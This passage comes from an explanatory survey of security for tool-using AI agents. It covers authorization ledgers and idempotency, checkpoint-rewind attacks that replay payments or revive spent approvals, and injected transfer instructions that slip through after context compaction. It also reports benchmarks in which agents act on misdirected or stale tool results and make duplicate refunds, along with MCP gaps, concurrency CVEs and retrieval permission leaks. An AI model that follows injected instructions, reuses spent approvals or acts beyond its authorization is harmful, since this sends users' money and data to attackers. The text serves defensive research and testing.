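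- *N_effect(α)* ≤ *b*: at most *b* effects occur in the outside world.

In the example, *b* is 1 and all three counts reach 2. The counts can also differ. If two workers check the same authorization at the same moment and both find it unused, the system has issued one use and admitted two. If the bank applies one admitted request twice, only the third bound, on effects, fails. For the refund agent, the claim that one confirmation produces at most one refund is the effect bound with *b* = 1.

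Suppose a customer buys two €40 kettles in one order, and both arrive broken. If the refund request contains only the order number and the amount, the two refunds have the same action identity. A service that blocked the second as a duplicate would leave the customer €40 short. The service can tell the refunds apart by their confirmation events, because a clerk decides on each refund separately and each decision has its own event. But if the clerk makes one decision and clicks the button twice, the confirmation screen has to return the same event both times, or the shop will accidentally authorize two refunds.

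### Issued, Prepared, Committed

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, enforces the bounds with a *ledger*, a lasting record of every authorization and how much of it remains. Each permitted use occupies a slot, which goes through three states.

1. **Issued.** The issuer checks that the confirmation covers this action and this budget, and looks for an existing record of *(σ, eᵤ)*. If there is none, it creates one. If there is one, it returns that record, so asking again does not add to the budget.
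2. **Prepared.** Before the call goes out, the ledger moves one slot from Issued to Prepared. This step is atomic, meaning that no other request can intervene halfway, so only one of two competing workers can take the slot. The ledger also assigns the idempotency key *k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)*, a hash of the record's identifier *ν*, the slot number *j* and the name of the tool.
3. **Committed.** The agent system makes the call with *k*. The receiving service returns a receipt containing the same key, and the ledger marks the slot as spent.

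In the $500 case, the system matches the second proposal to the existing record. The record's slot is still in Prepared because no receipt arrived, so the system repeats the call with the original *k*. The bank recognises the key and returns the first result without paying again.

The same ledger handles cancellation and delegation. A user can revoke a slot while it is in the Issued state, and if the revocation and the payment arrive at nearly the same time, the ledger determines which came first. When an agent delegates the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's share comes out of the delegating agent's budget.

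The guarantee that issuance and admission stay within the budget holds under several assumptions. The ledger must survive crashes and never return to an earlier state. Each user decision must have one stable identifier. Nobody can forge identities or the descriptions of what tools do. Calls with the same effect must receive the same action identity, and calls that differ in a way that matters must receive different ones.

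The effect bound also requires the receiving service to honour the key, because the ledger and the bank cannot record a payment in one joint step. Suppose the bank pays and the harness crashes before the receipt arrives. The slot is in Prepared, as it would be if the request had never reached the bank. If the bank ignores *k*, a retry pays twice, although the system issued and admitted only one use. Never retrying would avoid this, but some payments would then never happen. A shop whose payment service ignores the key can check the service's records for the payment before retrying, or leave the doubtful cases to a person.

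### How often agents repeat themselves

Xu and colleagues measured how common the problem is by interrupting 282 high-risk actions with each of four kinds of uncertain outcome. They ran every combination on three model families with three random seeds, for a total of 10,152 trajectories. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 of them (39.8%).

| What the agent experienced | Proposed the action again |
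|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The rates for the model families ranged from 36% to 44%, so one poor model does not explain the result. But every trajectory contained an uncertain outcome by design, and the four kinds were equally common. The 39.8% is the rate of repetition after such an outcome, so a shop would have to multiply it by how often its connections fail to estimate its own overall rate. A second proposal also does no harm if the rest of the system recognises it as a repeat, and the user would often want the agent to try again after a lost acknowledgement.

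Conventional single-use tokens did not help, because although they stopped every attempt to reuse *z₁*, the issuer supplied a fresh *z₂* for every equivalent request. This follows from how such tokens work, so the informative number is how often agents request a new token.

The researchers then compared several controls on 282 workflows, each containing different kinds of failure. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard check whether an action is authorized. SUDP issues single-use grants for an exact operation. The table gives the share of failures that the controls did not stop.

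| Control | Unauthorized first action | Altered arguments | Fresh token for a spent authorization | Same token or grant used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check alone | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use-counting alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
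| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check with CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are designed to judge actions rather than count them, so it would be unfair to treat the 100% entries as defects. The rows for a single kind of control are more useful because they show that checking authority and counting uses each fail on cases the other handles, so a system needs both.

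The last row matters most to anyone deciding what to build. CapLease gives the executing agent a signed document describing the authorization. Server Ledger keeps the same records and applies the same transitions, but leaves everything on the server and gives the agent only a reference. It matched CapLease in every replay test, including eight workers competing for one authorization, replayed confirmations and delegation two levels deep. Xu and colleagues conclude that replay safety comes from the durable state and its transactions, and that the signed document adds nothing to it. A shop with one payment system could get the same protection from a carefully written database table.

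The researchers also tested the scheme against crashes by killing and restarting processes in 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. They found no excess admissions, revived authorizations or duplicate effects, as long as the receiving service honoured the key. When a service ignored the key, a payment that completed before its receipt arrived was made twice. Another 7,896 tests with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 found no violations. Legitimate requests in those tests could use their whole budget, so the system did not avoid violations by refusing everything.

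Recognising equivalent calls was harder. Among 324 pairs of calls with the same effect, rules written for each tool cut the share not recognised as equivalent from 13.9% to 0.9%, or about three pairs. In another 324 pairs, where the two calls had different effects, no two paired calls received the same identity.

Mislabelling tools did far more damage. When the researchers labelled state-changing tools as read-only, the check on authority no longer applied to those tools, and unsafe actions went through in 9,302 of 9,584 cases. A reviewer should therefore examine both the ledger and who writes these labels.

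### Restoring an earlier state

Many agent frameworks can save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the agent's state, and return to it after an error or when the user wants to try something else. Returning to a checkpoint erases the agent's memory of any payment it has made since, but does not reverse the payment. The usual advice is to give each request a unique reference so that the service can recognise a retry. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that this advice assumes the second request will be identical to the first. An ordinary program normally does send an identical request, but a language model composes the request again and may invent a new reference.

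In *Action Replay*, one of two classes of attack described, a user asks the agent to send Bob $500. The model makes up a payment reference and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a receipt-confirmation service that Bob controls, and its malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, the model makes up a different reference, and the bank pays again. Bob can repeat this, and every payment looks normal in the bank's records.

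*Authority Resurrection* reuses a spent approval. An employee asks the agent to delete the data of a customer called Alice, and a manager approves with a single-use token. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment just after it received the approval. The agent has the token again and no memory of using it, so the employee directs it to delete another customer's data. A server that checks only the token's signature will accept the token again. Binding the approval to Alice's record would stop this version of the attack, but a payment to the same person could still go out twice, so the server also needs a record of spent tokens.

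Zheng and colleagues tested both on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Qwen3-32B with simulated outside services. All 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate action, and none of the 10 trials without a restore did. Reusing an approval worked in both attempts against a server that checked only signatures, but a server that recorded used approval tokens refused every attempt. These few trials on one model show that the mechanism works, but they don't give a rate for other systems.

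The researchers also collected reports of related problems from 12 frameworks. Users had reported emails that CrewAI sent again, repeated charges in n8n, and tools in LangGraph that ran a second time when the agent resumed. None of the 12 enforced exactly one execution per tool call. Issue reports like these can have many causes, and they don't show how often the failures occur. But one report, about HashiCorp's Vault, a server that stores passwords and keys, bears directly on the ledger in CapLease. A single-use token became valid again when an operator restored the database from a snapshot. Likewise, if a shop restored its ledger from last night's backup, every authorization used since that backup would become available again.

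Zheng and colleagues propose logging each irreversible call and having a second language model compare any call made after a restore with the log. If the new call means the same as a logged one, the agent receives the recorded response and nothing runs. If it differs, the system blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the work. The researchers had not built this, and they note that the second model could misjudge a call or that an attack could manipulate it.

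CapLease avoids part of the problem by calculating the key from a stored record, so the model has no reference to invent. The record has to stay outside whatever the checkpoint restores. (A restored agent may also act on tool results that are out of date, which is a separate failure.)

### Authorization after compaction

Compaction replaces the user's original words with a summary. Some defences, such as Progent, use the user's request to work out which actions an agent may take, and they assume that the latest user message contains what the user said. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, all of which put a model-written summary in the position of a user message.

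In one case, a user asks a banking agent how much he spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the transfer because the user's question doesn't authorize one. When the conversation is later compacted, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as a new request and permits one transfer to the attacker.

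Strictly speaking, this is not replay, because the user never authorized the transfer. But, like *z₂*, it is possible because the system has no independent record of what the user decided.

In a second experiment, the user really did authorize a payment. The user gave the landlord's account number and asked about a notice in which an attacker had stated a different account number as ordinary data. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), or in 59% when a stronger model wrote the policy. Policies derived from the user's own words never allowed it. When the researchers let an agent act on the summary's policy, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

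Better summaries would solve only part of this. Two newer models flagged an injected instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that retained the attacker's details, but they mostly left a false account number unmarked when it appeared as plain data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that reads only text. If *p_L* is the chance that it accepts a value from a legitimate record and *p_A* the chance that it accepts one from a forged record, then *p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)*, where TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how well anybody could distinguish the two kinds of text. If the imitation is perfect, this distance is zero and the system must accept forged records as often as legitimate ones.

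In their solution, the agent reads the summary, while the component that writes the policy receives only the user's own messages, each given a cryptographic tag when it arrived. An old message replayed later still has a valid tag, so the system also checks that the list of messages is complete and in the original order. The list must be complete because an attacker might leave out a message in which the user cancelled something. If any check fails, the policy permits no actions.

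In 608 trials with eight kinds of attack, this gate never admitted a forged or replayed message, or a list with a message missing. In 40 complete runs with attacks, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent was reading the summary. OpenAI has taken a simpler approach in Codex. Its built-in reviewer now attributes summaries to the assistant. After the researchers altered a summary in a saved session file, the earlier version of the reviewer approved 5 of 33 hostile calls, and the newer version approved none.

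The 91% figure comes from a modified version of Progent. The published version writes one policy at the start of a session, where a summary can't affect it. The researchers had it write a new policy for every request because agents completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions under the fixed policy. With the modified version, agents completed it in 41 of 60. The researchers tested their own gate on replayed benchmark sessions and had not yet built it into a product.

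The gate establishes what the user asked for but does not track how many times the agent has done it. The agent could still pay the rent twice on one genuine request, so the system would also need a ledger of completed actions.

### What MCP leaves unspecified

In May 2026 the NSA found that MCP did not supply these records, which would have given every tool connected through it some protection. Authorization was optional. Servers that used it relied on bearer tokens, and the specification had no mandatory rules for refreshing or revoking tokens or controlling their reuse. It only recommended expiry and rotation. The agency warned that these gaps could let attackers replay messages or take over valid sessions. MCP also did not enforce idempotency, leaving it to underlying specifications and their implementers. The agency recommended adding expiry times and replay-protection data to messages,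 and binding each request to its time and context.

The agency was describing the version of November 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists what the July 2026 version altered:

| Gap in the older version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Reuse of sessions | Sessions are gone, but a stolen handle or piece of saved state can pose the same risk if a server accepts possession as proof of authority. |
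| Life cycle of tokens | Clients may not reuse their own credentials with a different authorization server. The listed changes include no general rule on the expiry, revocation or reuse of access tokens. |
| Idempotency | The listed changes include no idempotency key. |

One change in the new version makes duplicate requests harder to detect. Under the older version, a client could reconnect after a broken connection and collect the messages it had missed. The new version removes this option, so the client has to resend the lost request with a new request ID. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but stopping does not reverse a refund already sent. When the same request arrives under a new ID, a server that compares only request IDs will treat it as new and pay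 again, as the issuer did with *z₂*.

The older version also remains in use, since the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript toolkit serves clients of both versions by default. A reviewer has to find out which version each connection uses.

The refund agent is safest when the refund tool's server looks up the clerk's confirmation in its own records and calculates the idempotency key from it. Because the model never handles the key, it can't change it. A tester can cut the connection just after the payment service pays and let the harness recover. A separate test can resend a recorded refund request with a new request ID and a fresh token. After each test, the payment service's records should contain only one refund for that confirmation.

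## Replay of tool results and saved state

An agent acts on what its tools return, and the harness may keep a tool result in a cache, a queue or a checkpoint long after the task that needed it has ended. *Tool-result replay* means delivering a genuine, unaltered tool result to a task or state where it is not valid. This can cause harm even in a system that counts every authorization correctly, because the agent may base its decision on facts about something else.

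*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines *tool-result misbinding* using a function *B(r, C)*, which is 1 if result *r* belongs to context *C* and 0 if it does not. Context here means the task, the state of the outside world and the point the work has reached, so it is broader than the text the model receives. A tool *f*, called with arguments *xₛ* in a source context *Cₛ*, returns the result *rₛ = f(xₛ)*, and normally *B(rₛ, Cₛ)* = 1. Misbinding occurs when an agent uses the same result in a target context *Cₜ* for which *B(rₛ, Cₜ)* = 0.

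In one example, task A checks the status of order 1837, and task B should cancel order 2941. A fault delivers the status of order 1837, which is accurate, to task B. The agent takes it to be about the order it should cancel, and cancels 1837 instead of 2941. One customer loses an order, and the other receives goods they no longer want.

### Why an integrity check passes

Unlike an injection, a replay doesn't add or alter content, so a hash or signature that reveals changes made after the tool produced a result will not detect it. The same *r* can give *B* = 1 in one context and *B* = 0 in another, so no check that examines only *r* can calculate *B*. Zhi and colleagues describe one case in which the stored result matched its source by content hash, but the agent still emailed the wrong attachment.

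The researchers also compared replay with injection. They gave seven models the same misdirected results, once unaltered (replay) and once with an added instruction to act on the wrong object (injection). DeepSeek-V4-Pro acted on the wrong object in every replay trial and in none of the injection trials. GLM-5.3 did so in 60% and 80% of replay trials in the two scenarios, and never under injection. GPT-5.5 was vulnerable to both, while Qwen3.8-Max did slightly worse under injection in one scenario. A good result on an injection test is therefore poor evidence that an agent will resist replay.

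### Four kinds of replay and four stages

Zhi and colleagues built a benchmark, ReplayBench, with 19 scenarios such as email, payments and cloud operations. It has four failure templates, shown here with examples from the refund agent:

| Template | What has gone wrong | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The result concerns another task or object | The lookup for one customer's kettle supports a refund on another customer's order |
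| Stale context | The situation has changed since the tool ran | A saved result shows an approval that staff have since withdrawn |
| Duplicate effect | The action that the result supports has already happened | An old "approved" result returns after the refund, and the agent pays again |
| Wrong order of events | Genuine results arrive in the wrong sequence | An approval arrives after the cancellation that replaced it |

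A stored result can reach the agent through three mechanisms. In *durable recovery*, a recovery process reads it from a lasting store of events. In *queue redelivery*, a worker takes it from a message queue. In *cache resume*, it returns with a saved session or checkpoint. The researchers wrote these mechanisms themselves to represent common designs, so their findings do not show that any particular product is vulnerable.

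The benchmark then measures how far each replay gets:

1. **Delivery:** the agent receives the misdirected result.
2. **Wrong action:** the model proposes a state-changing action that is incorrect for its task.
3. **Acceptance:** the proposed action passes the checks on execution.
4. **Final-state error:** an independent checker reloads the stored state of the test environment and finds it wrong.

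Each rate is a share of valid trials, which exclude runs that the model's provider blocked or that had empty replies. As with a failed injection, a final-state error rate of 0 does not show what stopped the replay, but the rates for the earlier stages do.

### The main test

The main test used only wrong-object replay. It covered eight models, three frameworks (LlamaIndex, LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK) and seven scenarios, with ten trials in each of the 168 configurations. The mean final-state error rate was 0.649, and in 64 configurations (38.1%) every valid trial ended in an error.

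| Model | Mean final-state error rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.967 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.843 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.610 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.219 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 0.019 |

The framework means were much closer together: 0.607 for LlamaIndex, 0.655 for the Agents SDK and 0.686 for LangGraph. Model choice accounted for about 74% of the variation between configurations, and framework choice for less than 1%. However, the framework could make a large difference in a single case, such as the email scenario, where Gemini-3.8-Flash had an error rate of 0 under LlamaIndex and 1.0 under the Agents SDK.

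Nearly all the misdirected results reached the agent, and nearly all the wrong actions went through, so the models differed mainly in how often they acted wrongly on those results. The harness in these runs did not check whether a result belonged to the task. A system with that check may do much better with the same model.

The paper also reports a mean of 0.989 "across the full benchmark", but this covers only GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex, not all eight models. It is taken over 228 configurations (19 scenarios, four templates and three mechanisms). The 0.649 covers more models but only one template, so comparing the two figures can't show that replay becomes more dangerous as the benchmark grows.

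For GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex, the seven scenarios in the main test averaged 0.843. The full benchmark has more scenarios and mechanisms, and its wrong-object replay template averaged 0.954. The other three templates reached 1.0 in all 171 of their configurations.

The researchers ran those three templates on all eight models in one scenario, cloud file sharing. The error rate was 1.0 in 64 of the 72 combinations of model, framework and template. In this scenario, Qwen3.8-Max made no errors under wrong-object replay but failed every trial under the other three templates. Even Claude-Opus-5 must have failed every trial in at least two of its nine combinations, since there were only eight exceptions and at least one belonged to GPT-5.6-Sol. A model may detect that a result names the wrong file, but it has much less evidence of a problem when the file is right and only the approval has lapsed.

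Clearer signs helped somewhat. When the researchers marked a very old result with its age and version, GPT-5.5's error rate in the file-sharing scenario fell from 1.0 to 0.6. An explicit notice that the authorization had been revoked lowered it to 0.2, but a general notice that the resource had changed had no effect. A developer could easily add such notices, but an error rate of 0.2 is still far too high for an agent that can issue refunds.

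### What the rates do and do not measure

The researchers started every replay trial with a binding fault they had created, so ReplayBench measures the final-state error rate once a fault affects a task (*e*) but does not estimate the probability that one will (*q*). The overall probability of harm from replay is *q × e*. With *e* = 0.649, one fault per 100,000 tasks would cause errors in about 6.5 tasks per million.

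The wording of the task may also have raised *e*. In the researchers' printed email case, the user asks the agent to verify attachment B and adds that if the check is still running and the session already shows an approved object, "you may act now using that object_id". The misdirected result supplies an approved object, attachment A, so the user's instructions seem to permit the wrong action.

A model that sends attachment A has arguably followed the instructions, though a careful assistant might notice that the approval was for a different attachment, as Claude-Opus-5 apparently did. The injection comparison reused runs from the main test wherever the setup matched, so the main email scenario probably had the same wording. A stricter test would remove the permission and measure how much of the error rate remains.

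The small number of trials affects the broad pattern less than the individual rates. When the researchers ran 30 trials instead of 10 for four configurations, the high rates stayed high and the low one stayed low, although individual rates moved by up to 17 percentage points.

### Checks outside the model

Zhi and colleagues tested three defences at the tool gateway, the code through which results and actions pass:

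| Defence | What the gateway requires | Where it stops the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Call-ID binding | The result comes from the call that the task is waiting for | Before delivery |
| One-shot ticket | The action carries an unused ticket for this session | Before execution |
| World-state epoch | The object's version number has not changed since the tool produced the result | Before execution |

An *epoch* is a counter that increases whenever an event such as a revocation, a cancellation or a completed action changes the object. The tests used GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex and covered wrong-object replay in email and all four templates in file sharing. Error rates were 70% to 100% without a defence and fell to 0% with any of the three defences. Under tickets and epochs, the model still proposed the wrong action in 80% to 100% of trials, but the gateway refused it.

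In a second phase, the agent made a fresh check and completed its task, and none of the defences blocked a legitimate action. This phase did not test legitimate reuse, such as caching a delivery address to avoid looking it up twice. Strict call-ID binding would reject the cached address unless the cache attached it to the new call, so a developer has to decide which results the system may reuse and for how long.

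A simpler check, *object-ID binding*, compares only the object named in the result with the object of the current task. It stopped wrong-object replay but failed every trial of duplicate-effect replay, because the file was the correct one and the agent had already shared it. It also failed all 10 trials each of stale and out-of-order replay. The recovery phase reset the environment before the checker's final reading, so the recorded final-state error rate for those two was 0, which on its own would make both failures look like successes.

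The tests do not fully explore the differences between the three stronger defences. Suppose the refund agent looks up an order correctly, and a clerk cancels the refund before the agent acts. Call-ID binding would accept the result because it belongs to the right call, but an epoch would show that the order has changed. However, it is unclear from the description of epochs why they also stopped wrong-object replay, where neither object needs to have changed. A shop should therefore check both the origin of a result and whether it is still current.

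The refund tool can do much of this by looking up the order itself immediately before it pays and ignoring the model's copy. It also has to check that the order matches the one in the customer's case. If a misdirected lookup result arrives before the clerk confirms the refund, the model may propose refunding the wrong order, and the clerk may confirm it without realising that the order belongs to somebody else.

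The model can also pick the wrong order by itself. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested five models on 60 tasks with six methods of using tools. The models never chose the wrong tool, but with the methods designed to act, they chose the wrong person or object in 24% to 26% of runs. Requiring enough evidence about the target before acting eliminated these errors in the test. After a wrong refund, an investigator therefore needs the delivery log to tell whether the runtime misdirected a result or the model picked the wrong order from correct results.

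### When a rollback separates a result from its object

A tool result can also become invalid without being moved, if what it describes changes. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. A rollback then restores the files from before the cleaning, but the agent still remembers the scan, so it may release the infected project as verified. The scan result is genuine and the restored files match what the agent saved, but the scan covered only the cleaned versions.

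A checkpoint restores only part of what the agent depends on. In slightly simplified notation, the system resumes in a state *X = (s, ρ, W)*, where *s* is the state the checkpoint restores, *ρ* is the rest of the agent system's internal state, and *W* is the outside world as it is now. The three parts can come from different moments, so they may form a combination that never existed in any uninterrupted run.

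The contents of *s* depend on the product. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own records, such as messages and completed steps. Hermes and Cline save project files, and Cline lets a user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B saves the files and memory of a whole sandbox, including running programs. Even E2B does not save *W*, which contains mailboxes, payment systems and other people's changes.

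Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which this can fail:

- the checkpoint omits part of the internal state;
- the parts it restores are inconsistent with one another;
- the outside world has changed since the checkpoint;
- a repeated step produces a different outcome;
- the agent has no record of an effect that it has already caused.

They demonstrated complete attacks that bypassed a malware check in Hermes, forwarded mail without authorization in Cline and made a duplicate payment in LangGraph. They also ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, for 1,735 executions, and found failures in every kind of checkpoint. The mix of failures depended on what each system restored. The user reports that Zheng and colleagues collected also describe a rewind in Google's Agent Development Kit that left outside state out of date and an undo in the code editor Cursor that reverted the work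 of unrelated agents.

Call-ID binding would not help in the malware example, because the scan result answered the agent's own call. An epoch counter would help only if restoring the files incremented it and the rollback could not reset it. It would be more direct to store a hash of the scanned files with the result and have the release tool compare it with the files it is about to publish. This links the result to the files that were scanned, which a hash of the result alone can't do.

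### Evidence that binding faults occur

The best-documented binding fault is CVE-2026-25536, a publicly catalogued vulnerability in the official TypeScript toolkit for MCP. GitHub's security advisory, *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), describes two separate errors, both most common in servers that keep no sessions.

The first involves the *transport*, the object that handles a server's connections. It keeps a table that maps each request number to the connection waiting for the answer. The toolkit's clients all number their requests from 0, so two clients can easily use the same number at the same time. If they share a transport, the second request overwrites the first one's entry, and the answer to the first client's request goes to the second client, even if no attacker has altered anything.

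The answer also carries the number that the second client is waiting for, so call-ID binding based on these numbers would accept the wrong result. A developer therefore has to use identifiers that are unique across all clients.

The second error occurs when several clients' transports share one server object. Connecting a new client overwrites the server's record of which transport to use. Progress messages and requests for user input can then go to the wrong client, so one user might receive a question about another user's task. Some final answers also fail to reach the original client, which then times out. The timeout may prompt the kind of retry that leads to duplicate payments.

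Servers that create a new server object and transport for every request are unaffected, as are systems with only one client. Version 1.26.0 added checks that produce an error when a developer reuses these objects unsafely. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and gives a severity of 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity. The integrity rating may understate the danger for an agent that acts on the wrong answer.

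The fault also affected software built on the toolkit. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warns that versions of the package mcp-handler before 1.1.0 could be used with the vulnerable toolkit, which could cause concurrent clients to share tool results and authentication data. These advisories are strong evidence that released software can send genuine results to the wrong client. They do not report whether any agent took a wrong action as a result, or how many servers met the conditions for the fault.

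The evidence about LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, is closer to ReplayBench but weaker. Zhi and colleagues cite a March 2026 issue about checkpoint data crossing between threads when simultaneous requests shared one agent. They describe it as a production report in which the contamination affected later tool calls. A user's report carries less weight than an advisory with an identified cause and a released fix.

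Other reports suggest that sharing objects between concurrent tasks is a recurring mistake. *Parallel astream() on the same compiled graph leaks messages between streams*, a forum post about the Python version of LangGraph, attributes the leak to a list that two runs shared because the code did not copy it. CNOE's *Per-Agent MongoDB Checkpoint Persistence* (2026) describes a supervisor and its sub-agents whose records collided because they stored checkpoints under one thread ID. The project now gives each agent separate storage.

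A unique session ID may not be enough to keep agents' state separate. In *Session state contamination happening in concurrent agno agent instants*, arun477, a user of the Agno framework, reported duplicated state between agents with different IDs. The problem disappeared when the agents ran in separate processes. Agno's *Per-request isolation delivers safer concurrency and simpler multi-tenant operations* (2026) announced a fresh copy of each agent for every request, to stop state leaking between requests.

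An attacker may be able to cause the mix-up on purpose. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Langchain/Langgraph-Checkpoint-Mongodb package* (2026) describes a flaw in a LangGraph component that stores checkpoints in a database. An attacker who controlled the identifier fields could submit a database operator instead of a thread's ID and retrieve another customer's saved state.

An agent can reuse old tool results even when they were delivered correctly. In *Agent with Checkpointer Reusing Tool Results in Continuing Conversations*, the developer juancarlos_la reported that an agent kept answering from earlier tool results when it should have called the tool again. Those results were already in the right conversation, so isolating sessions would not have helped, but an expiry time on each result might have.

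A tester can check for binding faults by having two clients send simultaneous requests with the same request number but a different order in each. Every result should reach the client that asked for it. The tester should repeat this under load and after a restart, because a single run can easily miss faults that depend on timing.

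## Restricted material entering the model's context

A mix-up between connections can put one customer's records into another customer's conversation, but restricted material often enters the model's context without any malfunction. For example, a search that selects documents only by how well they match the question can retrieve one that the person asking has no right to read.

*Context exposure* is the arrival of restricted material in the model-facing context, and a tester can check for it with an exact rule. Let *A(x, d)* be 1 if *x* may receive item *d*, and 0 otherwise. A model call for user *u*, task *t* and provider *v* exposes *d* if *d* is in the context and *A(u, d) × A(t, d) × A(v, d)* = 0. For example, the shop's clerks may read the fraud rules, and the shop's contract may let the model provider process them, but the shop has barred the rules from customers' cases. *A(t, d)*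 is therefore 0 for those cases, and it is an exposure if the rules enter the context.

*Outward disclosure* is the further step in which the material reaches somebody with no right to it.

### Whether exposure is a failure in itself

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) assume that a model may leak anything in its context, so they require the system to exclude restricted material before it assembles the context. Once a restricted document is in the context, the model can base a decision on it, paraphrase it, save it in a note or pass it to a tool. It can do so again at every later call. If an outside company hosts the model, that company has the document from the first call.

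Exposure is also easier to test than disclosure. To test for exposure, a tester can compare the assembled context with the permissions at one point in the loop. To test for disclosure, they have to follow every reply, tool call and saved note, possibly for months.

The opposing view is that a document does no harm if the model reads it but never reveals it. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues lean towards this view in a review of 72 papers, also titled *SoK*, on privacy in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of adding retrieved documents to a model's context. They define privacy as protection from improper disclosure and adversarial threats. But they also separate leaks of the stored dataset from leaks of retrieved passages, because where a leak begins determines where a developer can prevent it. Keeping documents out of the context also has a drawback, since the refund agent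 would probably catch more false claims if it could read the fraud rules.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) gives some evidence on how often exposure leads to unsafe actions. The researchers ran mem0, a memory system for agents, twice on the same data, which included records no longer valid. With mem0's usual filter on, the agents never received those records and took no unsafe action. With the filter off, the agents received the records in all 81 cases and chose the unsafe action in 341 of 810 trials (42.1%). A defence in the prompt lowered this only to 36.0%, and one applied to the output lowered it to 17.2%.

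Exposure therefore did no visible harm in more than half of the trials, but filtering before the model read anything worked better than either of those later defences. These results apply only loosely to restricted material, because the records were outdated rather than secret and the harm was a bad action rather than a leak.

The two views give different verdicts on the refund agent:

| Event | If exposure counts | If only disclosure counts |
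|---|---|---|
| The search adds the fraud rules to a customer's case, and the reply makes no use of them | Failure | No failure |
| The model reads the fraud rules and asks the customer for a photograph without explaining why | Failure | Unclear, since the request hints at a rule |
| The order lookup returns a customer's medical note, which the provider's contract excludes | Failure | Failure, since the provider now has the note |
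| A clerk asks the agent to explain the fraud rules, and the agent copies the explanation into an email to a customer | No failure, since the clerk may read the rules | Failure |

A threat model needs a claim about exposure and a claim about disclosure. If the fraud rules enter a customer's case and the reply omits them, the shop has been lucky, because nothing prevented the model from quoting them. A test for exposure alone would miss the clerk's case, where the context contained only permitted material but the agent sent some of it to the wrong person. The shop can still treat exposure without disclosure as less serious when deciding what to fix first.

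### How the material gets in

Many systems search with the service's permissions instead of the user's. Microsoft (2026) describes a common mistake with SharePoint, its document-sharing product. A developer gives an application the Sites.Read.All permission, which exposes every site in the organisation. Anyone who can question the application can then get information from documents they couldn't open in SharePoint. Copying the documents to a search index does not solve this, because the index doesn't natively support SharePoint's permissions. The developer has to copy the permissions along with each document.

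A tool can also return more than the task needs. For a broken kettle, the model needs the item, the price and the delivery date, but a general order lookup might add the customer's phone number and every earlier purchase. The principle of least privilege gives a component only the rights it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends this principle to the data in a tool's output. The tool should remove sensitive fields and return as little as possible to the model.

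Caches and long sessions can expose material even when the original access was legitimate. If the shop caches lookup results under the wording of the question, the second customer to ask "Where is my order?" will bring the first customer's address into the context. Arceo and Narsing point to a related problem in conversations that keep earlier material without rechecking permissions at each turn. If a manager opens a restricted report and a clerk continues the same session, the report is still in the history.

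Search engines add to this problem because they rank documents by relevance, regardless of permission. Arceo and Narsing define the set of documents that a safe search may return as {*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P(u, d)* = permit}, where *D* is the collection, *q* the query, *θ* a threshold and *P* the access policy for user *u*. An ordinary search applies only the relevance condition.

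### A search of six documents

A developer can apply the access policy after the search or make it part of the search. Suppose the refund agent looks for help with a broken kettle, and the harness wants the two best matches from these six documents:

| Document | Readers | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a false damage claim | Staff | 0.91 |
| Limits for customers with repeated claims | Staff | 0.88 |
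| Returns policy for damaged goods | Public | 0.84 |
| Known faults by supplier | Staff | 0.80 |
| How to pack a return | Public | 0.71 |
| Delivery times | Public | 0.32 |

With **filtering after retrieval**:

1. The database ranks all six documents and returns the top two, both for staff only.
2. The application checks each one against the policy and discards both.
3. The model receives nothing, although the returns policy would have answered the question.

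With **authorization inside the query**:

1. The application determines that a customer's case permits only public documents.
2. It sends this condition to the database along with the question.
3. The database ranks only the three public documents and returns the returns policy and the packing instructions.
4. The model receives both.

Neither method causes context exposure here, because both run the check before the model receives the results. Exposure would occur if the application sent all the results to the model and only then removed restricted titles from the list of sources in the answer.

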